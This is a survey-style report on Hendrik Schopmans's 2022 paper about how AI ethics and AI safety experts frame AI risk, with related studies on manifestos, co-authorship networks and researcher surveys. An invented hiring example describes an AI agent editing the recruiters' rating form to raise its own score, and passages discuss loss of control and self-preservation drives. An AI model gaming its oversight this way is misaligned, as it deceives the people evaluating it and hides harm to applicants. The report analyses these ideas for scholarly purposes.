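# Hendrik Schopmans on how experts frame AI risk, from coded bias to existential threat

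## The dispute among AI experts and the concepts used to study it

*From Coded Bias to Existential Threat*, a 2022 paper by Hendrik R. Schopmans, a political scientist at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, examines a disagreement among specialists about what is wrong with artificial intelligence. Its subtitle is *Expert Frames and the Epistemic Politics of AI Governance*. "Expert frames" are the ways different groups of experts present the problem, and "epistemic politics" is the contest over whose knowledge counts when governments and international organisations define it. The paper appears on pages 627 to 640 of the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which met at Keble College, Oxford, and online from 1 to 3 August 2022. AAAI's (2022) programme lists it among the online posters of 2 August. The bibliography entry in dblp's *AIES 2022* (2022) wrongly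 dates the meeting to May 2021. Schopmans came to the topic from international relations. According to SCRIPTS's *Hendrik Schopmans*, a profile page at a Berlin research cluster, the doctoral project behind this work concerned the global politics of AI, and earlier publications dealt with disputed islands and maritime resources.

"Coded bias" is discrimination that people build into software, usually without meaning to. The phrase recalls *Coded Bias*, a 2020 documentary about Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who found as a graduate student at MIT that face-detection software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. Shaping AI, a British research project, found that English-language expert controversies between 2012 and 2022 included face recognition, opaque systems, misinformation, the use of people's data without consent, the exploitation of workers and the environmental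 cost of large models. Experts also frame bias itself in different ways. Ulnicane (2023), in *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy*, distinguished a more technical framing from a more social one.

"Existential threat" refers to human extinction, or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual scenario in this debate, people build AI systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. This worry dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines would improve themselves until they far exceeded human intelligence. He added that they would need to be docile enough to tell us how to control them.

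*Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls the people concerned mainly with immediate impacts the "AI-Ethics community" and those concerned with existential threats the "AI-Safety community". This report uses "AI ethics" and "AI safety" in the same senses. The labels are convenient, but many researchers fit neither, and the two groups have long shared venues. On 2 August 2022, for example, one hour of short talks at AIES included Atoosa Kasirzadeh on algorithmic fairness and structural injustice, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone on the long-term impacts of AI, and Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on current AI as a potential existential risk factor.

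### Frames, epistemic communities and governance objects

Many researchers use a definition of framing that comes from the study of news. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a text. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it identified certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four parts, and a single sentence can contain more than one.

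To show that framing matters, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Given this wording, 72 percent chose the certain programme. When the researchers described the same options by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of none), only 22 percent did.

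Experts who disagree about AI usually point to different facts as well as using different words, so the experiment is a poor guide to how strongly an expert's frame influences people. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience, and this warning applies to any study of expert writing.

Two of Entman's other points apply more directly to AI. A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes, and once a frame has become a common term, anyone who avoids the term risks sounding uninformed. "Safety" is such a term, and people still dispute its meaning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts a use of the word that covers independent audits, discrimination and bias with its use in California's SB 1047, a bill focused on preventing mass casualties or major financial damage.

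Frames need people to put them forward. For the experts who do so, political scientists have a term from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

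- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their domain
- standards for judging whether a piece of knowledge is valid
- a common policy enterprise, that is, a set of practices directed at those problems

Haas argues that experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials who do not understand the ozone layer, for example, cannot tell what their country's interest in it is, so they ask specialists. The specialists supply an interpretation rather than raw data, and if they gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their interpretation becomes part of how those bodies work. Haas adds that how far governments follow the experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states. One study in the same issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed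 from political conflict.

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's concept of an epistemic community to AI researchers and workers as a single group, pointing to their access to company and government leaders and to respected numerical evidence on bias and error rates. This works for campaigns on which most of them agree, but less well for the dispute in Schopmans's title, where the parties differ over causes and over what counts as evidence. Members of an epistemic community are supposed to agree on both. Treating AI ethics and AI safety as separate, competing communities fits Haas's definition better, though neither has ever been fully uniform.

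In Haas's account, officials already face a problem and need help understanding it. Object-centered theory, a newer line of work in international relations, deals with an earlier stage, when something first becomes a problem that institutions can govern. A governance object is something that people, including experts, have defined in a way that lets institutions treat it as something to govern. In the conference abstract *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge*, Schopmans explains the theory in terms of competition between groups of experts, each trying to get its own representation of the object accepted as authoritative. The winning representation shapes how international organisations see the problem and respond to it.

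Climate is the clearest example. *Producing the Climate* (2016) traces how the climate entered world politics as a geophysical object, though it could have been a bioecological one. In the 1950s, state agencies, especially parts of the US military, steered and accelerated the geophysical sciences, and climate politics still uses the terms those sciences set. People also have to maintain an object after defining it. In *Oceans, Objects, and Infrastructures*, Bueger and Stockbruegger (2024) study the arrangements that keep "maritime piracy" coherent as a thing to govern.

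This argument is about which events people group together, what they call them, and who then has the standing to deal with them. It doesn't imply that the harms are imaginary, since pirates board ships whatever theory of piracy people hold. *Studying the Assembling of Expertise in Global Governance* (2025) goes further than Haas did, arguing that political processes also decide which knowledge counts as expertise. In the case of AI, a regulator who takes "AI" to mean software that sorts people will write different rules, and hire different advisers, from one who takes it to mean a future system that could outwit its makers. In *The global governance of … what exactly?*, Schopmans (2026) directly addresses this dispute over what "AI" refers to.

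### One system under two frames

An invented case shows how the parts of a frame fit together. It is an illustration and not a finding of Schopmans's paper.

A company buys an AI agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants, writes to them and books interviews. The developer trained it by rewarding rankings that resembled the company's past hiring decisions. After some months, the company has learned that the agent ranks women below men with similar records, and that it once edited the form on which recruiters rate its work, so that its rating went up.

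| Part of the frame | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Women lose interviews they had earned, and nobody tells them why. | The agent tampered with the means by which people oversee it. |
| Cause | The model learned from a record of biased hiring, and the company deployed it without asking who would bear the errors. | Training rewarded a high score, and nobody can yet check what goals the model picked up along the way. |
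| Moral judgement | This is unjust to the applicants, and the company and developer owe them an account. | Building stronger systems on the same method is reckless towards everyone. |
| Remedy | Independent audits, disclosure, a right of appeal, perhaps a ban on this use | Tests for deception, containment, research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), perhaps a halt to stronger models |
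| Expertise | Auditors, discrimination lawyers, social scientists, applicants themselves | Alignment researchers, security engineers, analysts of catastrophic risk |

Both columns can be true at once. An expert in either camp could accept every fact in the case and still think the other camp had focused on the less important ones. The causes overlap, since in both accounts the developer rewarded something easy to measure instead of what people wanted. But the columns differ on the remedy, and therefore on who gets hired to carry it out. An audit for sex discrimination would probably miss the edited form, and the rejected women would learn nothing from a test for deception.

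The dispute has more than two sides. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines manifestos from existential-risk proponents, critical AI scholars and accelerationists. The accelerationists regard regulation as premature and a threat to innovation. They would value an AI hiring agent for making hiring faster and expect the next version to fix its faults.

### How the dispute stood before 2022

People had described this split well before Schopmans, mostly in terms of time. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on the potential for radically transformative AI later.

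In Baum's history, the futurists came first. Early researchers such as Good and Marvin Minsky expected human-level machines soon. When those failed to arrive, most of the field moved to narrow, practical systems and grew embarrassed by the grand predictions. This was the start of the presentists. Later, deep learning produced impressive applications, which made present-day AI matter more and the old predictions look less silly. At about the same time, in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which won serious attention for the idea that advanced AI might escape human control.

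A backlash quickly followed, and Baum took a 2016 newspaper essay by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, as representative of it. Crawford called the talk of existential threat a distraction from discrimination that was already entering machine-learning algorithms. Her essay discussed both of the risks in Schopmans's title, which came six years later. Others objected on different grounds. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention, and Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that it could deserve attention.

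Baum's account of motives explains why Ng and Crawford, an unlikely pair, belong to the same faction. Many presentists are engineers who find long-term AI speculative and untestable and who worry about the field's respectability. They may have no interest in social questions. Futurists' motives also vary. Some want to build general machine intelligence because they see it as the great intellectual prize. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be so many more of them that even a small chance of AI ending human history outweighs most present concerns. Baum noted the irony that the same principle of equality drives opposition to racial bias. His factions are therefore broader than the AI ethics and AI safety communities. Presentists include the AI ethics community and futurists include the AI safety community, but each faction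 also has members who do not share that community's concerns.

Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists, whether focused on the near or the long term, could promote a norm of caring about consequences, work on technical problems that matter for any AI system, and help governments recruit people who understand the technology. Baum expected the norms to last, so that researchers who learned to care about the effects of current systems would still do so with future ones. That is plausible, but Baum supported it mainly by analogy with the durability of norms against slavery, racism and sexism. Baum's description of the factions is based on reading and personal acquaintance with them, not on a survey or a systematic sample.

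In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on a practical measure between parties who have not agreed on their reasons for it. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement will not be resolved soon and the practical need is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. For AI, Stix and Maas suggested rules on military uses, norms about publishing research open to misuse, action against AI-made disinformation, and protection from opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. Both camps could vote for the same law on such systems, though one might worry about surveillance by companies now and the other about a future regime that uses AI to make its values permanent.

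Stix and Maas argued for acting quickly because policymakers who see experts quarrelling may start to treat them as interest groups, and because early framings of a technology tend to harden. They contrasted the public feud over nanotechnology in the early 2000s with scientists' united opposition to missile defences, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. From these cases and a third, the 1975 Asilomar conference at which biologists set shared standards for genetic engineering, they concluded that experts gain significant influence over policy by collaborating. They were more cautious about whether this would hold for AI. Three cases are weak support even for the general conclusion, since factors other than unity could explain each outcome.

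They also listed ways such agreements can fail. An agreement may break when the technology changes. It may cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or its wording may be so broad, as with "responsible AI development", that it commits nobody to anything. That last failure could easily happen with the hiring agent. Both camps would sign a rule to "test the system before deployment", then resume arguing over what to test for and whom to hire as testers.

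## What Schopmans and others find by reading expert texts

Before the conference met, the 2022 paper's subtitle changed from *Mapping Expert Frames for AI Governance*, as AIES at one point listed it, to one that includes the phrase "epistemic politics" and puts more weight on the rivalry between the groups. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study of the AI safety community, cites Schopmans for the idea that an epistemic community has "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production".

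In 2019 Greene, Hoffmann and Stark applied frame analysis to prominent public statements endorsing ethical design for AI and machine learning. They found that the statements adopted some critics' language but used it within a narrow, expert-driven view that treats the technology's course as more or less given. Such a view leaves little room for asking whether to build a system at all. The finding also suggests that vocabulary alone is a poor guide for sorting texts by frame, since a critic and the company being criticized may both write about fairness.

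### AI as a "future object"

In the undated conference paper *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge*, Schopmans considers what happens when no group wins. Object-centered theory tends to assume that experts finish competing over a definition before international organisations act. Schopmans argues that for some things the competition goes on, and may even sharpen as the thing becomes politically important. Schopmans calls these things "future objects", with emerging technologies as the main example, and the argument runs as follows:

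1. An emerging technology is uncertain, and people can reasonably interpret it in many ways.
2. Groups of experts therefore describe it in mutually exclusive ways. They disagree about what it is, why it is a problem and what policy should do about it.
3. Because they disagree about the thing itself, they have no common language in which to settle the argument.
4. No description becomes authoritative.
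5. Without a coherent scientific view, international organisations are less likely to act decisively.

Schopmans contrasts AI with the climate, which people can observe relatively well. Two climate scientists who disagree about warming can at least consult the same temperature record. In AI, one group may measure how often a system misjudges women while another asks whether a much stronger system would accept correction, and progress on either question does little to answer the other.

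The second step is the most open to doubt. In the hiring example, the two camps differed only in emphasis. Their views did not exclude each other, which leaves room for the sort of practical agreement that Stix and Maas proposed. Experts do contradict each other on some questions, such as whether present methods could ever produce a system that escapes human control, but a regulator writing rules on hiring software may never need to answer that question.

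The contrast with climate is also less sharp than it looks. Climate policy depends on projections for decades ahead, and *Producing the Climate* showed that the climate could be defined as a political object in more than one way. Much of AI, including its error rates, can already be observed, so "future object" fits the argument about highly capable systems better than it fits AI as a whole. If the term is right, the dispute should ease as researchers find ways to observe the behaviour that people worry about.

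In Haas's account, uncertainty gives experts influence because it makes officials turn to them. In Schopmans's account, however, uncertainty about AI itself produces too many experts with incompatible answers. The two accounts fit together if experts' influence depends on whether they agree. Officials who do not understand ozone can defer to ozone scientists, but with AI they first have to choose which experts to defer to.

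Schopmans states the last step as an expectation and takes the European Commission's work on a regulatory framework for AI as the case, using expert interviews. The Commission is a demanding case because people who draft a law on AI have to write down what AI is. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, with stricter obligations for uses it classes as high-risk, which looks decisive in the ordinary sense of the word. One could still defend the expectation by arguing that sorting systems by use allowed lawmakers to act without settling what AI is, or that they would have acted sooner or differently if the experts had agreed. Both arguments are plausible, but they show that the expectation needs a definition of "decisively" strict enough for a case to count against it.

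### From an unsettled object to a contingent one

There was much more AI governance to explain by the time of the 2026 handbook chapter, *The global governance of … what exactly?* In it, Schopmans uses historical analysis to trace how expert knowledge shaped both AI's arrival on the global policy agenda and the institutions and rules that followed. Schopmans argues that experts helped make AI an object of governance in the first place, and that the result could have turned out otherwise. This challenges the view of experts as neutral problem-solvers whom governments call in once a problem exists.

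In the conference paper, rivalry among experts explains why organisations may respond weakly, whereas in the chapter it helps explain the form the response took. The chapter also expands the setting from one European institution to global governance, and the evidence from interviews to a longer history. The two works are compatible because people can evidently govern something without agreeing on what it is. *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Furendal and Lundgren, 2026), the opening chapter of the same volume, defines AI broadly as computational systems that can do tasks which typically require human intelligence. This covers both a program that ranks applicants and a machine that could outwit its makers. Such a definition lets people with different fears work on the same rules, but it does not answer Schopmans's question of what exactly they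 are governing.

It is harder to show that an outcome could have been different than to show that experts influenced it. A historian can show influence by tracing a phrase from a report into a resolution, but showing contingency also requires an alternative that had a real chance and an account of what stopped it. For climate, the bioecological version is such an alternative, and the US military's support for the geophysical sciences partly explains why it didn't prevail. For AI, one candidate would be a world in which governments left hiring software to employment law, medical software to medical regulators and so on, and never treated "AI" as one subject. That world is easy to imagine, but whether it was ever likely is a question for the historical record. Commercial growth alone might have led governments to treat AI as one subject, whatever the experts wrote.

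The chapter counts a wide range of people as experts, from computer scientists to civil society actors. This makes sense for AI, since campaigners and advocacy groups have helped define it. But a campaign may be held together only by its aims, whereas Haas's epistemic communities shared standards for judging whether knowledge is valid. And if anyone who helps define AI counts as an expert, the claim that experts defined it is true by definition. The argument is most informative when the analyst can identify the experts before knowing whose definition prevailed.

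### Three manifestos side by side

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg (University of Copenhagen) and Gleb Papyshev (Lingnan University, Hong Kong) look more closely at how rival groups write. Their main concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, which they take from the science-studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff. An imaginary is a shared public vision, adopted by institutions, of a desirable future that science and technology would bring about. It is broader than a frame because it includes a picture of the good society as well as a problem to fix.

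Oldenburg and Papyshev picked one text for each of three groups. For existential-risk proponents, they read *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. For accelerationists, they read *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and for critical scholars, the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They examined the same four things in each text: the hoped-for or feared future it describes, the social order it assumes, the role it gives science and technology, and how much control it attributes to people.

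| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What future is in view? | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity unless states halt or strictly control its development. | Technology and growth bring abundance. | Technology serves marginalised communities, and people may refuse harmful systems. |
| Who matters in society? | Everyone stands to lose, and AI companies and researchers are not treating the danger seriously. | Builders and entrepreneurs make progress; regulators and sceptics obstruct it. | Affected communities help design the research, and researchers pay them for it. |
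| What is technology's role? | AI could take over scientific discovery itself, beyond human understanding. | It is the main source of material and moral progress. | It is political, and its value depends on who uses it and for what. |
| Who can change the course? | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities and grassroots movements |

The last row shows most directly how a view of the problem gives some people authority over it. MIRI's remedy needs people who can judge when a system is too dangerous to build. Andreessen's needs investors and founders, and very few officials. DAIR's gives standing to the people on whom others use the technology, who are hardly treated as experts in the other two texts. Of the three, only DAIR puts refusal at the centre. MIRI also wants development stopped, but because of what a superintelligent system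 would do to everyone, whereas DAIR's objection can apply to a modest system that works as intended.

The main finding of *The Stories We Govern By* is that the three texts are all deterministic. Each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. By default, MIRI expects catastrophe, DAIR expects deeper inequality, and Andreessen expects prosperity, provided governments don't interfere.

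That finding is weaker than it first appears, because so much of it depends on the word "unless". An engineer who warns that a bridge will fall unless someone repairs it is not a fatalist. MIRI's text asks for political action, and DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that technology runs on a fixed course, so Oldenburg and Papyshev have to attribute to it a second, "structural" determinism about power in society. They also set out to study how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", a question that assumes its answer. Later they find deterministic thinking in the policies of the EU, the UK, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. A term that fits the EU's risk categories, an American threshold based on computing power and Russia's wish for technological independence is of little use for distinguishing them. A narrower claim does hold up, which is that each text describes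 a single turning point with a single adequate response, and that someone who accepts this picture will have little patience for other measures.

The choice of texts also matters. A statement of how an institute does its research will naturally cover future systems less than a document called *The Problem*. The texts were also written up to three years apart, while the field was changing a great deal. Oldenburg and Papyshev fairly describe their study as a snapshot. They also review a much larger earlier study by Bakiner (2023), who analysed 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act and likewise found that groups framed their concerns in distinct and often conflicting ways. That study supports the general pattern more firmly than three manifestos can.

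In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a pragmatic approach instead of determinism. They take it from *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024), which places it between the belief that only better technology can solve society's problems and a scepticism centred on AI's unacceptable risks. Regulators would keep public records of the harm and benefit that AI systems cause, provide redress, test rules in pilot programmes and revise them. An obvious objection is that nobody could revise the rules after human extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that regulators can treat worst cases as hypotheses. They point to nuclear power, where American regulators learned from Three Mile Island and Fukushima while also modelling rare accidents. They concede that the comparison may fail, because losing to a superior AI might leave no second chance,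 and they do not resolve this problem.

Pragmatists and MIRI disagree mainly about whether serious AI failures would come after smaller, visible ones. If they would, learning from incidents is a good policy, but if not, regulators may learn the wrong lessons from them. Pragmatism is also a frame, not a neutral position, because it has a problem (dogmatism), a remedy (trial and revision) and preferred experts (people who record and evaluate incidents).

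### What a frame's origins say about its truth

Readers of such studies often conclude that a warning is false, or at least inflated, because it brings money, attention or a role in decisions to the people who issue it. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, offers material for this inference. It opens in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril compares this strategy to that of AI companies, which he says fill the debate with possible future risks instead of doubt.

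If that is right about the companies' motives, it would explain why they talk about extinction and give officials a reason to check whether that talk displaces rules on present harms. But it wouldn't tell anyone how likely extinction is. In the tobacco case, researchers settled whether smoking causes cancer through medical studies, not by looking at the companies' interest in doubt.

The same holds for every camp. Auditors gain from laws that require bias audits, and alignment researchers gain from public funding for their work. Andreessen invests in technology companies and argues against regulating them. In the hiring example, an investigator could check the company's records to see whether the agent ranked women lower and whether it edited the recruiters' form. The answers don't depend on who would win the contract to investigate.

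Experts' interests have some bearing on how much to believe their warnings. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a group of experts raise the alarm. If they would do so with probability 0.8 were the danger real and 0.4 were it not, the alarm doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If they have so much to gain that they would raise it with probability 0.8 either way, the official should stay at 10 percent. Self-interest of this kind can make testimony worthless, but it can't make it evidence of safety. It also doesn't weaken any argument or measurement that the official can check without trusting the experts.

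It is therefore better to criticise a frame for its content. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take both current and long-term risks from AI seriously, but object to what they see as analytic weaknesses in extreme positions, such as those built around superintelligence. Defenders of those positions can answer this objection with reasons, but the charge of serving the industry is much harder to answer, since even a sincere and accurate warning might serve it.

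Constructivists, who study how people make things into political problems, can reasonably reply that they never meant to rule on which risks are real. They ask, as Schopmans does, how some risks and not others become things that institutions can govern. Size alone can't explain this, since governments neglect some large dangers and regulate some small ones. The question is worth asking whatever the truth about the risks. As *Studying the Assembling of Expertise in Global Governance* points out, international organisations largely justify their policies as based on evidence and expertise, so it matters how they came to rely on this evidence and these experts.

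The reply works as long as the scholar stays with that question, which is difficult. Someone who recommends moving attention away from extinction, or towards it, needs a view on how likely extinction is. *The Stories We Govern By* recommends against letting speculative worst cases drive policy, which depends on such a view, and a scholar cannot get one from reading manifestos. The same difficulty can arise even when the scholar only describes what happened. A frame may have prevailed partly because the evidence for it was strong, and a scholar who sets the evidence aside on principle may credit its success to money or good connections. A scholar who calls an outcome contingent is claiming that the facts alone would not have made it inevitable, and so has to know something about the facts.

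### From the text to the decision

Close reading can show how a position fits together and what its supporters would have to give up to compromise, but it is a poor way to tell how many people hold that position. Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI may reject MIRI's demand for a halt, and many people who study algorithmic bias may disagree with DAIR about refusal. Reading more documents helps, but people who write manifestos or answer government consultations are probably more committed than their colleagues.

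Entman's warning about audiences applies to officials too. A law may resemble a manifesto because its drafters read the manifesto, because both reflect the same news events, or because officials already wanted the measure and picked up the wording afterwards. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not explain how these ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they suggest that future researchers interview the people involved. Schopmans partly does this by using interviews in the Commission study. But officials who are asked why a rule looks the way it does have more reason to credit the experts than to mention political pressures, such as a minister wanting the rule finished before an election.

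## What studies of the expert groups show

*The Gender Code* (2025), which concerns gender in the global governance of AI, cites Schopmans's 2022 paper and lists it next to a work on ethical AI and illiberal backlash politics that Schopmans wrote with J. Cupać. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also cite the paper, and they apply the concept of an epistemic community, as Schopmans uses it, to the people who work on AI safety.

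Ahmed and colleagues asked how people build and maintain the AI safety community. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one. These groups share an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement for doing as much good as possible with available resources) and longtermism (the view that people in the far future matter as much as people now). The study examines how members meet and produce knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

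Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how these fit together by imagining a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. The student gets friends, a career and research questions from the same people, and picks up their moral convictions and technical beliefs together. This could explain how newcomers acquire the values and causal beliefs that Haas expected members to share. It also suggests that the community does not depend on any one donor. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

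Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out AI ethics and other communities, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. Researchers on algorithmic fairness also have their own conferences, mentors and funders. Evidence from forums and prizes, like evidence from manifestos, over-represents a group's committed members. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, supports the view that AI safety is a separate intellectual world. It argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

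### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared the AI safety and ethics communities by their co-authorships. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The yearly counts in the published version rise from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

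The researchers assigned papers to camps by keyword. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1, a paper with only ethics keywords scores 0, and anything in between is "mixed". By this measure, 44.6 percent of the papers were purely safety, 45.9 percent purely ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

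The main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. With two camps of similar size, chance alone would give about half. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between camps counts against each camp's figure but only once in the total. For every such collaboration there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83 percent, were within a camp.

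That arithmetic works only with two groups, but Roytburg and Miller class 51 percent of the authors in their network (those with at least two papers) as mixed. They must have either left these authors out of the 83.1 percent or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the figure omits the people most likely to connect the camps. The 51 percent isn't a reliable count of people who connect the camps either, since an author with twenty safety papers and a single ethics keyword in one of them would also be classed as mixed.

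Some of the measured separation also comes from the method itself. Researchers are labelled by their papers, so two people who write all their papers together automatically get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors many times, but the shuffled networks lack this built-in similarity, so the check doesn't correct for it. Computer vision and translation researchers would probably also look separate on this test, though nobody thinks they are in conflict. A comparison with other pairs of specialities would show how unusual 83 percent is.

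Roytburg and Miller's other figures suggest a milder separation. They counted how many pairs of authors they could connect in five steps from co-author to co-author. They could connect 16.9 percent of pairs with one author in each camp, compared with 21.5 percent when the camp labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs within safety but only 15.0 percent for pairs within ethics, so a randomly chosen ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author. This fits a scattered ethics community better than two isolated camps.

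Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, which means that most of this dependence on a few authors comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

The labels record a paper's topic, not how important its authors think that topic is. The safety list includes "jailbreaking", "interpretability" and "human feedback", and the instructions to the language model gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of AI safety. Someone could publish several such papers without ever thinking about human extinction. The labels match the two frames well enough in the hiring example, where a study of the edited rating form would score as safety and a study of the women's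 rankings as ethics. The corpus also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe does its work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers mainly by where they came from, not by keyword. Their ethics corpus was the complete proceedings of AIES and a second conference, FAccT (1,770 papers). Their safety corpus combined an earlier collection with work from 35 safety labs and from individual authors (1,780 papers). As expected, the ethics papers addressed injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers focused on anticipating risks from AI's capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Roytburg and Miller also see a large overlap in subject matter, and conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional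 than intellectual.

They suggest that two arguments may keep people apart. One is the distraction argument, and the other, which they call the scoping argument, is an engineer's complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Both are plausible causes, but a map of co-authorships can't test them. Researchers may instead be working with people from their own departments. Sharing a venue may not help much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that attend the same conference and talk past one another.

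### What researchers worry about

Most people who build or study AI belong to neither community, and surveys show their views better than published papers do. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey by a University College London team of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and coded 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of answers.

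Karanam presents this as a corrective to media talk of extinction. It applies equally to coded bias, the other half of Schopmans's title, because only 4.5 percent mentioned bias. The ranking also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. They had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together these could total about 10 percent, roughly level with malicious use, though the true total may be lower because an answer could receive more than one code. Grouping bias with privacy and inequality would similarly raise the total for ethical concerns.

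The question also measures priority rather than belief. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may still worry most about losing a job next year. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) instead asked people whether they agreed with particular statements. Of those who responded, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention and still get too much publicity, but holding both doesn't match either camp's stated position.

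Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
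| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differ from the other expert groups on the off switch and on whether people exaggerate the risks, but much less on self-preservation. The sample included very few of them, and since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, the data suggest there were seven. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

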